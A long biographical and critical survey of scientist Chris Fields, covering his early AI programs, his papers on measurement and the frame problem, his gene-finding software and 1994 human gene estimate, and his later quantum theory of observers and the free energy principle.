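# Chris Fields: from philosophy and genome informatics to the physics of observation

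## Training in physics and philosophy, and early work on artificial intelligence

Chris Fields is an independent scientist who studies the physical requirements for one system to observe another. By "observer" he means any physical system that exchanges information with its surroundings, so both cells and people are observers. He came to the subject through nuclear physics, philosophy, artificial intelligence and genetics.

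Fields took a bachelor's degree in physics at Louisiana State University in 1977 and a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Colorado in 1985, according to the Allen Discovery Center, a biology research centre at Tufts University. In the late 1980s he worked on artificial intelligence at New Mexico State University in Las Cruces. According to the biography on *Chris Fields*, a podcast listing on Chartable, he then worked on software for the Human Genome Project, became founding scientific director of the National Center for Genome Resources in Santa Fe, and later became chief scientific officer of a new company, Molecular Informatics. While he was at the company, Kathryn Brown asked him about scientists who are bored with their work for *Changing Disciplines Can Offer Personal And Professional Satisfaction*, and he told her, "I can't imagine continuing to work on something if that's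 the case." After some years away from research, he returned to it without a university post.

Five co-authors recur in Fields's later work. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts, has worked with him since 2014. Karl Friston is a neuroscientist, James Glazebrook a mathematician, Antonino Marcianò a theoretical physicist, and Donald Hoffman a cognitive scientist who works on perception.

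Fields's early work in physics is harder to document. The Chartable biography describes him as an experimental physicist at the start of his career and lists nuclear physics first among the subjects of his more than 150 refereed papers. Rankless' *Chris Fields* page, which uses data from the OpenAlex database, credits him with 36 papers in nuclear physics research. That number is only a rough guide, because databases confuse him, Christopher A. Fields, with Christopher J. Fields, a bioinformatician at the University of Illinois. For example, VIICTR's *Christopher J Fields* page, an automatically compiled profile of the bioinformatician, includes a September 2026 paper on consciousness by Fields and Glazebrook. Chartable gives the field of the doctoral thesis more specifically as the philosophy of science. Neither biography gives a title, and Fields did not cite the thesis in his 1989 paper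 on measurement or in the 1995 paper on the mind discussed below.

### Programs for incomplete data

Expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s, applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. They worked poorly on cases the specialists had not foreseen. Fields and his colleagues in Las Cruces wanted programs for what they called unstructured task environments, where the data are noisy and the problems may be new. Their 1988 architecture, Model Generative Reasoning (MGR), assembled candidate models of a situation from stored pieces of knowledge and compared them with the facts, whereas an expert system followed one fixed chain of rules. *Incorporating Dynamic Control into the Model Generative Reasoning System* (Fields, Coombs and colleagues, 1988) addressed how such a program should choose its next operation as it runs. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, a co-author, was still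 writing with Fields in 2020. MGR became the basis of Fields's first gene-finding software.

Fields, Newberry and colleagues (1992), in *MERCURY*, applied similar thinking to estimating weather conditions across a region from a few scattered stations. McWilliams (1997), in *Real-Time Thermal Risk Assessment for the Dismounted Soldier*, described a US Army program with the same name and purpose. It is very probably a descendant, since the 1992 paper cites an earlier McWilliams report on the Army's requirements. The Army version covered an area of about 250 by 250 kilometres, sometimes with fewer than ten stations. It laid a grid over the terrain and, for each grid point without a nearby station, looked for a representative one within two grid spacings and in a similar setting. It used if-then rules for choices of this kind, such as which rate of cooling with altitude to apply, and ordinary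 formulas for the arithmetic. The Army used the resulting maps to estimate how long soldiers could work in the heat before they needed rest.

The third project was hardware. Deyong, Findley and Fields (1992) designed, built and tested prototype chips that combined analog and digital circuits to imitate a nerve cell, and reported encouraging results. Patent number 5,355,435, *Asynchronous temporal neural processing element* (DeYong, Eskridge and colleagues, 1994), followed on 11 October 1994. Its circuit closely follows the electrical behaviour of neurons with chemical synapses. Separate components stand in for the synapses, dendrites, cell body and axon, and signals arrive and leave without a shared clock. The inventors meant the chip for signals whose timing carries the information. New Mexico State University's technology transfer company owns the patent.

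### Measurement before the return to physics

Fields was also among the first contributors to the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The computer-science bibliography page *Chris Fields* lists twelve items by him in the journal up to 2022, including two from its first year, 1989. One of these has the journal's name as its title, and the other is the one that matters for his later physics.

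Some neural-network researchers had suggested that networks which change continuously in time might compute things that no digital computer could. The standard for such claims is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In *Consequences of nonclassical measurement for the algorithmic description of continuous dynamical systems* (1989), Fields addressed the suggestion by asking what it means for a physical system to compute. A virtual machine is a computer defined by its states and permitted steps, regardless of what it is made of. To claim that a physical system runs a given virtual machine, one must match the machine's states one to one with measurably distinct states of the system.

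In classical physics, a measurement can be as fine as the experimenter likes and need not disturb anything. This makes it far too easy to match a physical process to a computation. A continuous motion from one state to another passes through as many intermediate states as an analyst wants, so the analyst can read it as a run of any computation.

Quantum physics removes that freedom, because a sharper measurement requires more energy, and the energy disturbs the system. At coarse resolution the system therefore has a limited number of distinguishable states, and a Turing machine can simulate it. At fine resolution its behaviour becomes partly random, and only the probabilities of moving from one state to another can be specified. An ordinary computer can calculate those probabilities too. Fields concluded that a Turing machine can simulate any behaviour a continuous system can show.

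The definition of measurement in this argument is more important for his career than the conclusion. Fields defined a measurement as any interaction with an external system that transfers energy, and hence information, so no intelligent agent has to be present. He admitted that this leads to a regress, because the state of the measuring system must also be measured. In practice, the chain stops at a person who notices that something has changed.

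Shores (2009), in *Argument from Noise, 4. Three Arguments, 4.2 Argument from Measure*, summarises two objections that the philosopher Whit Schonbein published in 2005. Schonbein pointed out that mathematicians have models of analog neural networks that compute functions beyond any Turing machine. He also thought it a mistake to infer from the fact that nobody can measure these states that they make no difference to what the system does. The first objection is weak against Fields, because those networks rely on quantities of unlimited precision, and whether physical systems have such quantities is the point in dispute. The second is harder to answer. Fields replied, in effect, that there are no dynamics underneath the observable ones, which is a philosophical position about quantum theory that does not follow from the experiments supporting the theory.

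He returned to the theme in 1995 with the article *Observables, measurements, and virtual machines*, so his interest in observers was well established while he was working in genome informatics.

### The frame problem

The same 1995 issue contained an article on the frame problem, which Fields and Dietrich have worked on for most of their careers. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed it in 1969 for robots that reason in formal logic. It is the problem of working out, without checking everything, what an action leaves unchanged.

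A robot is in a room with a red block and a blue cup on a table. Its program has one rule about moving things, which is that an object moved to a place is then at that place. After the robot puts the block on a shelf, it can deduce where the block is, but not that the block is still red or that the cup is still on the table, because in logic a statement that held before the action must be justified again afterwards. The programmer can add a rule that moving an object preserves its colour, another about the positions of other objects, and so on for nearly every pairing of an action with a property. Ten actions and twenty properties would require about two hundred rules, almost all of them obvious.

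Logicians found ways around this, chiefly a default rule that anything an action's description does not mention stays the same. The 2009 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the technical problem "largely solved". But the default rule fails if the cup was standing on the block, because it implies that the cup has not moved when it is actually on the shelf or broken. A designer can add rules for objects that rest on other objects, objects that are tied together, and a block that was holding a door open. Eventually these rules can cover a closed room with few objects, but they can never cover the open world, which is the version of the problem Fields cares about.

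The philosopher Jerry Fodor had turned the frame problem into a problem about the human mind. In his modularity thesis, vision, hearing and the other senses are modules, each restricted to its own store of information. A separate central processor decides what to believe. Any fact may bear on any hypothesis it considers (Fodor called this property "isotropic"), and its confidence in each belief depends on all its other beliefs ("Quineian", after the philosopher W. V. Quine). Fodor thought that such a processor solves the frame problem routinely, and that science would not find out how for a very long time.

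In *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (1995), Dietrich and Fields replied that no such processor could exist. People usually discover what was relevant only afterwards. When biologists rediscovered Mendel's genetics, for example, they took it for a rival to Darwin's theory of evolution. A computer that must not miss relevant evidence would have to examine all the evidence, which would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. If it prunes the search, it may discard something relevant, and its information is then restricted, which makes it a module by Fodor's own definition. Updating beliefs raises a similar difficulty. People generate most beliefs on demand and do not store them (such as the belief that it is dark inside your liver), so a processor would have to generate every belief it could hold before checking each against the latest one. Their last argument,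 which rests on the 1989 paper, is that if a Turing machine can simulate every measurable behaviour, a processor that no Turing machine could simulate is not a physical thing.

This argument is effective against a mind that never overlooks anything. Fodor had asked only for a "nonarbitrary" sample of the relevant evidence, but Dietrich and Fields take this to require all the evidence, because they treat every incomplete selection as arbitrary. In a note they concede that heuristics, the rules of thumb programmers use to prune a search, are not arbitrary in the everyday sense. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a mind that usually finds what matters, and their own proposal describes one. They suggest that people search "promiscuously", comparing a new hypothesis with beliefs that resemble it only slightly as well as with the obviously relevant ones. This was a sketch, and they did not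 build a program to test it.

In 2013 Fields considered how humans deal with the frame problem. He observed that discussions of the problem assume that the robot knows which object is which before and after the action. A robot that leaves a room and returns to find a red block on the shelf must know that it is the same block before it can ask whether the block has kept its colour. People put considerable mental effort into that judgment. Fields argued that they use all the information their cognitive architecture makes available for the frame problem to re-identify objects, so that for humans the frame problem and object re-identification are the same problem. The argument draws on what is known about perception and the brain. Its weak point is the claim that people use all of this information, because it is very hard to show that any mental resource is fully used. In *Visual re-identification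 of individual objects*, Fields (2015) listed as open questions how much built-in knowledge about objects, identity and time re-identification requires, and what the feeling of familiarity contributes.

### Equivalence with the halting problem

In *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, Dietrich and Fields (2020) went further and offered a proof that the open-world frame problem is unsolvable. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. The newsletter Computer Things illustrates how powerful the procedure would be with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple program can try the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception, so anyone able to tell whether that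 program halts could settle the conjecture.

The proof begins with a finite agent *A* in an environment *E* larger than itself. Since its memory is only a part of it, *A* can represent only a part of *E*. The agent observes one part of *E*, called *E<sub>A</sub>*, but not the rest, called *E<sub>U</sub>*. It has to predict its own next state, which depends on its next input from *E<sub>A</sub>*. That input depends in turn on what is happening in *E<sub>U</sub>*. Dietrich and Fields treat this prediction as the frame problem, and they assume, in the agent's favor, that it has a full copy of its own program.

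They then argue in both directions. For the first, let *a* be the algorithm that produces the next state of agent and environment together, and let *i* be their current joint state. The agent knows its own share of *a* and the state of *E<sub>A</sub>*, but not the state of *E<sub>U</sub>*. If it cannot deduce what the environment will do next, it cannot deduce *a* or *i*, so it cannot build a procedure that decides whether *a* halts on *i*. Because *A* could be any finite agent, no finite agent can solve the halting problem.

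The solver in the halting problem is given both the program and the input. The agent here has neither, so its problem is different. Even a working halting procedure would not let a robot determine what is behind a closed door.

For the other direction, the authors assume Turing's result. They say the agent then cannot deduce that its next state is not a halting state, even if it has all of *i*, and so cannot deduce its next state. As written, this does not follow, because Turing's result concerns whether a program will ever stop, with no limit on the number of steps. Anyone who has a program and its current state can find the next state by running the program for one step.

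Dietrich and Fields add a second version based on Rice's theorem, according to which no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program computes a given function. (The standard proof, set out in the LessWrong post *Rice's theorem and the halting problem*, puts an arbitrary program in front of one that computes the function, so that the combination computes it only if the first program halts.) It follows that no general method can tell which programs solve the frame problem. This is correct, but it assumes that solutions exist and shows only that they are hard to recognise. Similarly, many programs add two numbers correctly, although no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program does.

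A small change to the argument supports part of the result more firmly. Suppose the robot's action is to press a key that starts an arbitrary program on a computer in the room, and a lamp lights when the program stops. A method that could always determine whether the action will leave the lamp dark forever would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. The argument covers effects with no time limit, in a world that contains a computer with unlimited memory. It reduces the halting problem to the question of what actions leave unchanged, but not the reverse. The argument still rules out a general algorithm for answering that question in such a world.

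Undecidability does not exclude rules of thumb that usually work. It means that every program fails on some cases, but not that those cases are common. A warehouse robot that assumes objects stay put unless they were touching something it moved may be right nearly every time. Dietrich and Fields accept this in the conclusion of their 2020 paper, where they call all solutions heuristic and liable to fail unpredictably. They give climate change, antibiotic resistance and the Covid-19 pandemic as examples of such failure, but missing or neglected information is a more likely cause in these cases than an uncomputable function.

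Dietrich and Fields also consider a quantum version of the problem, which concerns entanglement, a relation in which the joint state of two systems cannot be written as a state of one times a state of the other. They argue that an agent cannot work out how its action changes the entanglement within its environment, because it receives only a finite string of bits fixed by its interaction with the environment, and the string carries no information about how the environment is divided internally. They call this problem undecidable as well, although the obstacle is again a lack of access. They conjecture that the quantum version is strictly harder than the halting problem.

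## Finding and counting genes in the Human Genome Project

Fields began writing software to find genes in early 1988, while still at New Mexico State University. The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the roughly three billion bases of human DNA, started in 1990 and would produce long stretches of sequence in which the locations of the genes were unknown. Biologists had already identified some genes in the laboratory, so Fields could compare a program's predictions with known answers, which he could not do with his arguments about the frame problem.

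DNA is a chain of four bases, written A, C, G and T. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA, cuts out stretches called introns at points called splice sites, and joins the remaining pieces, the exons. The cell then reads the joined message three bases at a time, from a start signal to a stop signal. Each group of three, called a codon, specifies one amino acid of the protein. Nearly all introns begin with GT and end with AG, but these pairs are far too common to identify a splice site on their own. If all four bases were equally frequent, GT would occur by chance about once every 16 bases, or 2,500 times in 40,000 bases.

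### How gm predicted a gene

The gene-finding tools of the time left much of the work to the biologist. Fields wanted a program that would predict every exon and intron of every gene in a sequence, and the resulting proteins, without help from the user. He called it gm, for "gene mapper". *Identification of Genes in Anonymous DNA Sequences* (Fields, 1994) describes how gm developed. It was his final report to the US Department of Energy, which had paid for most of the work.

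The program first marked every place that might be a splice site, a start or stop signal, or the signal near the end of a gene where the cell adds a tail to the RNA. It scored each one using consensus matrices, which are tables of how often each base occurs at each position around known signals of that kind. It then assembled the marked sites into possible genes, working from one end of the sequence to the other, and kept only those whose exons fitted together in a single reading frame. Suppose a gene has two exons with 100 and 80 coding bases, which together make 60 complete codons. If the program put the end of the first exon one base too late, it would read every codon in the second exon out of step. It would miss the real stop signal and probably find a false one earlier, because 3 of the 64 possible codons mean "stop".

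Many wrong models pass this test, so gm also checked base composition and codon use. Each species uses some codons more often than others, and exons and introns contain different mixes of bases. The program discarded models whose exons or introns did not resemble known ones in these respects.

The 1988 prototype used MGR, Fields's earlier program for building models from stored knowledge, to assemble the genes. It ran on two computers at once, a Unix workstation for the sequence analysis and a Lisp machine, a type of computer built for AI programs, for the assembly. It was too slow for regular use. Fields and Carol Soderlund, a computer specialist at the university, then rewrote the program in C and replaced MGR with routines from image-analysis software. They released this version, gm 1.0, on 1 January 1990 and presented it as a practical tool in *gm* (Fields and Soderlund, 1990). The program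 could predict a gene with several exons in a few seconds. Users could ask for every model that satisfied their settings, or only for the models that gave the longest protein from each region.

Version 2.0 followed on 31 January 1992 with a faster assembly method and a more sensitive test of composition. The test counted short "words" of DNA, of a user-chosen length, and compared their frequencies with those in known sequences by taking the logarithm of the ratio. A word three times as common in exons as in introns would count as strongly for an exon as a word three times as rare would count against it. When applied to the regions beside candidate splice sites, the test more than halved the number of false sites in some sequences.

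Fields and Soderlund tested gm 1.0 mainly on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long worm that biologists use as a model organism. The program regularly predicted more than 95% of the protein sequence correctly. It also predicted several unknown exons of *unc-22*, a gene that encodes an unusually large protein.

The worm was a favourable case because Fields and Soderlund had developed the program mainly on worm sequences, and because worm introns average only 267 bases, compared with about 3,300 in humans. The percentage also refers to protein sequence, and a program can get most of the sequence right while making a mistake in many of the genes. Genscan, a leading program of 1997, identified about 80% of the exons in a set of human test genes, but on the human genome it got every exon right in only about one gene in ten. Soderlund, Shanmugam and colleagues (1992), in *gm*, wrote that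 biologists knew only a small and biased sample of genes, so nobody could yet write software to detect them all.

Work on the consensus matrices also led Fields to measure, in 1990, how much information each position around the worm's splice sites carries. A position that always has the same base carries two bits, and one where all four bases are equally common carries none. He found that the sites at the start of long introns carry more information than those at the start of short ones. In RNA, where U replaces T, the typical intron begins GUAAGU, and the second GU is conserved in the worm's long introns but not in its short ones. This suggested that cells recognise long and short introns differently. He and his colleagues did not find the same difference in plants or fruit flies, although in flies another splicing signal was positioned differently in short and long introns. Other researchers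 later found that lengthening a short fruit-fly intron by as few as 16 bases stopped splicing in the test tube, which supports the idea that length matters in at least some species.

### Human DNA and expressed sequence tags

In July 1991 Fields began a one-year visit to the laboratory of J. Craig Venter at the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, where automated machines were sequencing human DNA. There he helped analyse two stretches totalling 165,000 bases. The team used gm 2.0 with other programs, including GRAIL, which finds coding regions with a neural network, and BLAST, which searches databases for similar sequences. Of the eight genes they identified, one had already been sequenced, two resembled known mammalian genes, and five were unlike anything in the databases.

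The team checked those five in the laboratory. Researchers can copy a cell's messenger RNA into complementary DNA (cDNA) and store the copies in a collection called a library. The team made short pieces of DNA that matched the predicted exons and used them to search cDNA libraries with the polymerase chain reaction, which multiplies a sequence only if it is present. They found all five, so cells do transcribe these genes. The test was a good check for false predictions, but it could not reveal genes that the programs had missed. It also does not show how well gm would have done alone.

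Venter's group also looked for genes in cDNA rather than in the genome itself. They picked cDNA copies at random from a library and read a short stretch of each, called an expressed sequence tag (EST). An EST is evidence that a gene is active, and researchers can compare it with known genes to guess what the gene does. Fields and eight co-authors published *Sequence identification of 2375 human brain genes* in *Nature* in 1992. A paper on 3,400 more ESTs from the human brain followed in 1993.

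Venter founded The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR) in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in July 1992. Fields joined at the start, took the gm project with him and directed the department of genome informatics. By 1994 he thought that ESTs would largely replace programs like his. He wrote that finding genes in new DNA would become "trivial" once researchers had sequenced at least one member of every family of similar genes. He was right that comparison with known sequences would be the most reliable method, and modern gene catalogues start from it. But EST projects missed many genes and exons, and more than two thousand human sequences are still listed as protein-coding in some of the main catalogues but not in others.

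A random sample of cDNA can also be misleading if yeast or bacterial DNA has contaminated the library, because the contaminating genes look like new human ones. A database search can detect them only if someone has already sequenced them. *A quality control algorithm for DNA sequencing projects* (White, Dunning and colleagues, 1993), on which Fields was the last author, introduced a statistical test that avoids this difficulty. It compared how often each of the 4,096 possible six-base words occurred in EST collections and in known human, worm, yeast and *Escherichia coli* sequences.

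The test could not distinguish the worm from yeast, whose profiles are similar, but it separated the other pairs with better than 95% confidence. Human brain ESTs from three libraries looked human, but a supposedly human collection from a commercial library of white blood cells looked like yeast. The team compared that collection's sequences with the public databases and found many exact or nearly exact matches to yeast and bacteria. *Science* reported the contamination in March 1993. The matches are strong evidence that the method works on a badly contaminated collection. It is less suited to judging a single EST, because a read of 300 bases contains fewer than 300 of the 4,096 words.

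### The 1994 gene count

Researchers could also use TIGR's collection of ESTs to estimate how many genes humans have. At the time, guesses ranged from about 30,000 to 120,000. In *How many genes in the human genome?* (1994), Fields, Adams and colleagues predicted between 60,000 and 70,000. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, interviewed Fields that week and set out the steps behind the estimate.

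The team took 3,483 different human coding sequences from a public database, leaving out immune system genes and some other categories. TIGR's ESTs matched 1,877 of them, or 54%. If the known genes were typical, the ESTs should also include about 54% of the unknown ones. Dividing the number of different genes among the ESTs by 0.54 gave an estimate of 77,700 genes in total, which implies that the ESTs came from about 42,000 genes.

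Counting those different genes is difficult because a gene's RNA can be thousands of bases long, while an EST covers only a few hundred. Two ESTs from opposite ends of one unknown gene do not overlap, so they look like two genes. The calculation therefore requires an estimate of the collection's redundancy, meaning how often it contains the same gene more than once. The team guessed about 50%. Different assumptions about redundancy lowered the total to between 52,000 and 64,000. According to BioWorld, the team then corrected for the uneven spread of genes across the genome and arrived at 60,000 to 70,000.

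GENCODE, a project that catalogues human and mouse genes, listed 19,442 protein-coding genes in release 50, published in June 2026. The 1994 estimate was more than three times that number.

Most of the error must be in the number of genes the ESTs were thought to represent. Even the lowest total, 52,000, implies that the ESTs came from about 28,000 different genes, which is more than humans have. No change to the 54% could have corrected that. If 54% was right for all genes, the ESTs came from only about 10,500 of them, a quarter of the 42,000 implied by the first calculation. Either the redundancy was much greater than the team had guessed or many of the ESTs did not come from protein-coding genes, and both are likely.

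The assumption that known genes were typical was also doubtful, but it probably made the estimate too low rather than too high. Very active genes produce more RNA, which makes them easier to discover and more likely to appear among randomly chosen ESTs. The ESTs would then have included less than 54% of the unknown genes, and dividing by that smaller fraction would have given a larger total.

Some of the surplus may have been RNA that cells make but do not translate into protein. Fields warned in the interview that "gene" can mean almost anything. GENCODE now lists 35,885 genes for long non-coding RNA, and adding these to the protein-coding genes gives about 55,000, much closer to his figure. That does not make the estimate correct, because the team had calibrated it on protein-coding sequences. It is also unclear how many of the non-coding genes do anything. In Spahich and Gerhard's *How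 Many Genes Do Humans Have?*, the computational biologist Steven Salzberg puts their number at 15,000 to 20,000. He says that scientists know the functions of less than 5% of them and that the rest "might just be noise".

An independent method seemed to support the 1994 figure. A group in Edinburgh had estimated that the genome contains 45,000 CpG islands, regions rich in the bases C and G that often lie beside genes. The group had found islands at 56% of sequenced genes, which suggested about 80,000 genes. The TIGR team reworked this calculation and got 67,000, within their own range. But 45,000 islands is more than twice the number of protein-coding genes, so this method also relied on a count that was too high for estimating genes. Of the estimates the team surveyed, 20,000 was the closest to the modern count. It came from dividing the part of the genome that cells were thought to transcribe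 by the size of an average gene.

Many other estimates were even less accurate. The usual figure in the early 1990s was 100,000, and the Human Genome Project did not lower its own estimate to between 20,000 and 25,000 until 2004.

### A database open to its users

Fields returned to New Mexico for his post at the National Center for Genome Resources, a non-profit organisation that opened in Santa Fe in July 1994. Its main project was the Genome Sequence DataBase (GSDB). According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Program Report* (1997), the staff regarded the database as "community-owned" and believed that researchers knew their subjects better than any curator could.

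Harger, Skupski and colleagues, including Fields, described how this worked in *The Genome Sequence DataBase version 1.0 (GSDB)* (1997). They cited a chapter by Fields for the idea of a database that serves all of molecular biology as a shared laboratory notebook. Existing archives stored a sequence and the notes on it as one entry. GSDB gave the sequence and each feature on it, such as a gene, separate identifiers and owners. If one laboratory deposited a stretch of DNA and another later found a gene in it, the second could add the gene under its own name without the first's permission, and neither could alter the other's work. If a program had predicted the gene, the record could include the program's name, its settings and the date of the run, so that others could repeat the analysis.

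The design made it easy to add knowledge that would otherwise have stayed in printed papers. It also allowed contradictory notes on the same sequence, since Harger and colleagues treated each note as an independent observation with its own author and left users to decide which to believe. The paper gives no figures for how many researchers contributed notes on other people's sequences.

By the time it appeared, Fields had left for Molecular Informatics, a Santa Fe company that, as Brown reported, built data systems for organising gene sequences. Twelve of his co-authors on the GSDB paper had moved there too.

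## A physical theory of observers, and the free energy principle in quantum form

After his years in genomics, Fields spent a long time in the private sector and then outside it, doing no science. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion*, he told the neuroscientist Mark Solms that a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio was one of his reasons for returning to science. An older influence was the physicist John Wheeler, who thought that information is the most basic thing in physics. In high school, Fields received a preprint of Wheeler's "Is Physics Legislated by Cosmogony?", which contained a drawing of the universe looking at itself. He told Solms that it had a deep effect on him, though one "not expressed for a long, long time".

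### What an observer has to know

Fields's 1989 definition of measurement left open what kind of system receives the information. He took up that question in *If physics is an information science, what is an observer?* (2011). Physicists usually treat the observer as any quantum system that interacts with the one being observed. Fields called this a "Galilean" observer, a point of view with no knowledge of its own. A real experimenter has to know which object in the laboratory is the voltmeter and recognise it an hour later, even though its needle has moved.

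Fields relied here on a theorem that Edward Moore proved in 1956. It shows that no finite series of tests on a sealed machine can establish which machine it is. If a lamp comes on each of the first thousand times someone presses a button, the machine may contain a simple switch, or a counter that turns the lamp off for good at press 1,001. Experimenters can identify their instruments because they already know, for example, what a voltmeter looks like and what readings it can give. Fields concluded that every observer must physically contain such information.

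He also criticised the usual explanation of why everyday objects look definite, which is that contact with their surroundings hides their quantum behaviour (decoherence). Fields argued that this is circular, because the calculation starts by treating the object and its surroundings as separate. He further claimed that separate systems exist only relative to observers. Moore's theorem does not support so strong a claim. An observer needs prior knowledge to recognise a voltmeter, but the voltmeter may have a boundary whether or not anyone recognises it.

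By 2014 Fields was discussing these ideas with Hoffman and Levin, whom he thanked in *Building the Observer into the System* (2014).

### From two systems to a screen

Fields worked out the mathematical theory mainly with Glazebrook and Marcianò. *The physical meaning of the holographic principle* (Fields, Glazebrook and Marcianò, 2022) gives the clearest account. It divides a finite, isolated system *U* into two parts, *A* and *B*. *A* could be a bacterium and *B* everything else. An operator called the Hamiltonian represents the energy of *U* and determines how *U* changes. It has three parts: *H<sub>A</sub>* and *H<sub>B</sub>* for what happens inside *A* and *B*, and *H<sub>AB</sub>* for the interaction between them.

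The theory then requires *A* and *B* to be separable, so that each has a state of its own. Two electrons, one with its spin up and the other with its spin down, are separable. If they are in an equal combination of "up, down" and "down, up", they are entangled, and neither has a definite spin state of its own. Separability is an approximation that holds when the interaction is weak and the time is short. It also depends on how one describes the parts. In *The Physics of Free Will*, an interview with hbarjournal, Fields traced this point to a 2001 paper by Paolo Zanardi.

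Under these conditions, the interaction takes the form

*H<sub>AB</sub>* = *β<sup>k</sup>* *k*<sub>B</sub> *T<sup>k</sup>* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *α<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>* *M<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>*, with *i* running from 1 to *N*.

The letter *k* stands for *A* or *B*, since each side has its own description of the interaction. Each *M<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>* is an operator with two outcomes, +1 and −1, so it amounts to a yes/no question, and *N* is the number of questions. The weights *α<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>* lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *T<sup>k</sup>* is the temperature, and Boltzmann's constant *k*<sub>B</sub> converts it into energy. The factor *β<sup>k</sup>* is at least ln 2, about 0.69, and is larger for a system that uses energy less efficiently. The operators on one side commute, so the order of the questions does not affect the answers.

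The limit on *β<sup>k</sup>* comes from Landauer's principle, which states that recording one bit irreversibly takes at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of energy. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (Fields, Friston and colleagues, 2022) also derives a minimum time of roughly 30 femtoseconds per bit at that temperature, about as long as a chemical bond takes to vibrate.

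When *N* is 3, the answers form one of eight strings, from 000 to 111, and recording all three bits takes at least 9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. If the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, each string corresponds to a different energy, so reading the string also measures the energy that *A* and *B* exchange. If the weights are equal, the strings 110, 101 and 011 have the same energy, so the energy alone does not identify the string.

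The formula as written does not give the total of 9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Because the weights add up to 1, the energy cannot exceed *β<sup>k</sup>k*<sub>B</sub>*T<sup>k</sup>*, however many bits there are. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, multiply the right-hand side by *N*, which makes the scale of the energy consistent with an energy requirement per bit.

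Fields and colleagues picture the interaction as an array of *N* quantum bits, or qubits, between *A* and *B*. In each cycle, *B* sets the qubits and *A* reads them, then *A* sets them and *B* reads them. The array is a mathematical device, not a membrane or other part of either system. All the information *A* can get about *B* passes through the array, so changes inside *B* that leave *H<sub>AB</sub>* the same have no effect on *A*.

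This is why they call the array a holographic screen. Jacob Bekenstein had found that the entropy of a black hole is proportional to the area of its horizon. Gerard 't Hooft generalised this into the holographic principle, which holds that a surface can encode everything that happens inside it, with the amount of information limited by the surface's area. Fields and colleagues argue that the principle follows from the quantum theory of separable systems. Their argument shows that the information is finite, since *N* yes/no questions cannot yield more than *N* bits, but it doesn't explain the connection with area. They get that connection by putting each qubit in a small cell of spacetime and choosing the cell's minimum size to preserve the known limit.

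### Reference frames

So far the bits have no meaning. Suppose that *B* sets all three qubits to "up" along its own vertical axis. If *A* measures along the same axis, it reads 111. If *A*'s axis is at right angles to *B*'s, each qubit is equally likely to come out up or down, so *A* gets each of the eight possible strings with probability 1/8. *A* cannot distinguish this from noise.

An axis used this way is a quantum reference frame, a physical system that gives a measurement its meaning and that quantum theory also describes. Clocks and metre sticks are familiar examples. An observer must already have its own frame to use an external one, because a metre stick is useless to a system that cannot compare lengths. No finite string of bits can fully specify a reference frame. For example, two people on the telephone cannot agree on a direction in space unless both can refer to something like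 the stars or the Earth's magnetic field.

An observer also divides the screen's bits into those it observes as its environment, those that serve as its memory, and those that supply it with energy and carry away its waste heat without being observed. Some of the observed bits must stay constant so that the observer can recognise an object while the others vary, as with the voltmeter and its needle. Fields and colleagues define an agent as any system whose internal workings treat the bits differently in this way, a definition so broad that a thermostat probably meets it.

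Fields and Glazebrook wrote without Marcianò about networks of classifiers and about contextuality, the dependence of a result on what else one measures. Glazebrook therefore probably supplied much of the category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. In this part of the theory, a reference frame is a hierarchy of classifiers. For example, simple classifiers might detect a dial, a needle and a scale, and a higher one would combine their outputs to identify a voltmeter. If two hierarchies do not combine into one consistent hierarchy, an observer cannot use both at once, and switching between them can change the results.

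Marcianò, who works on quantum field theory and gravity at Fudan University in Shanghai, joined them for the papers on holography and on topological quantum field theories. The three used topological theories, which depend only on how the parts of a space connect and not on the distances between them, to represent repeated measurements. In 2024, with the mathematician Emanuele Zappala, they argued that two observers who share a perfectly entangled pair of particles cannot distinguish this from their two locations being the same point. They presented this as a version of the conjecture that entanglement and wormholes are equivalent.

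### The free energy principle and its quantum form

Friston's free energy principle says that a system which stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were reducing the error of its predictions about them. Its classical version depends on a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states that makes the inside of the system statistically independent of the outside, given those states. Sensory states in the blanket carry influences inwards and active states carry them outwards. The free energy *F* satisfies

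*F*(*π*) = −log *P*(*π*) + *D*<sub>KL</sub>[*Q<sub>μ</sub>*(*η*) ‖ *P*(*η*|*b*)] ≥ −log *P*(*π*).

Here *η* is the state of the outside world, *b* the state of the blanket and *μ* the internal state, while *π* is *b* and *μ* together. The surprisal, −log *P*(*π*), is large when the system is in an improbable state. The internal state encodes a probability distribution over outside states, *Q<sub>μ</sub>*(*η*), and *P*(*η*|*b*) is the correct distribution given the state of the blanket. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative, so the free energy is never less than the surprisal.

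For example, a bacterium in a state with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.30, using natural logarithms. Given the state of its receptors, the probability that food is nearby is 0.8, but its internal chemistry encodes 0.5. The mismatch adds 0.22, so the free energy is 2.53 after rounding. If the chemistry changes to encode 0.8 and the probability of the bacterium's state remains 0.1, the free energy falls to 2.30. To reduce it further, the bacterium must reach a more probable state, perhaps by swimming somewhere else.

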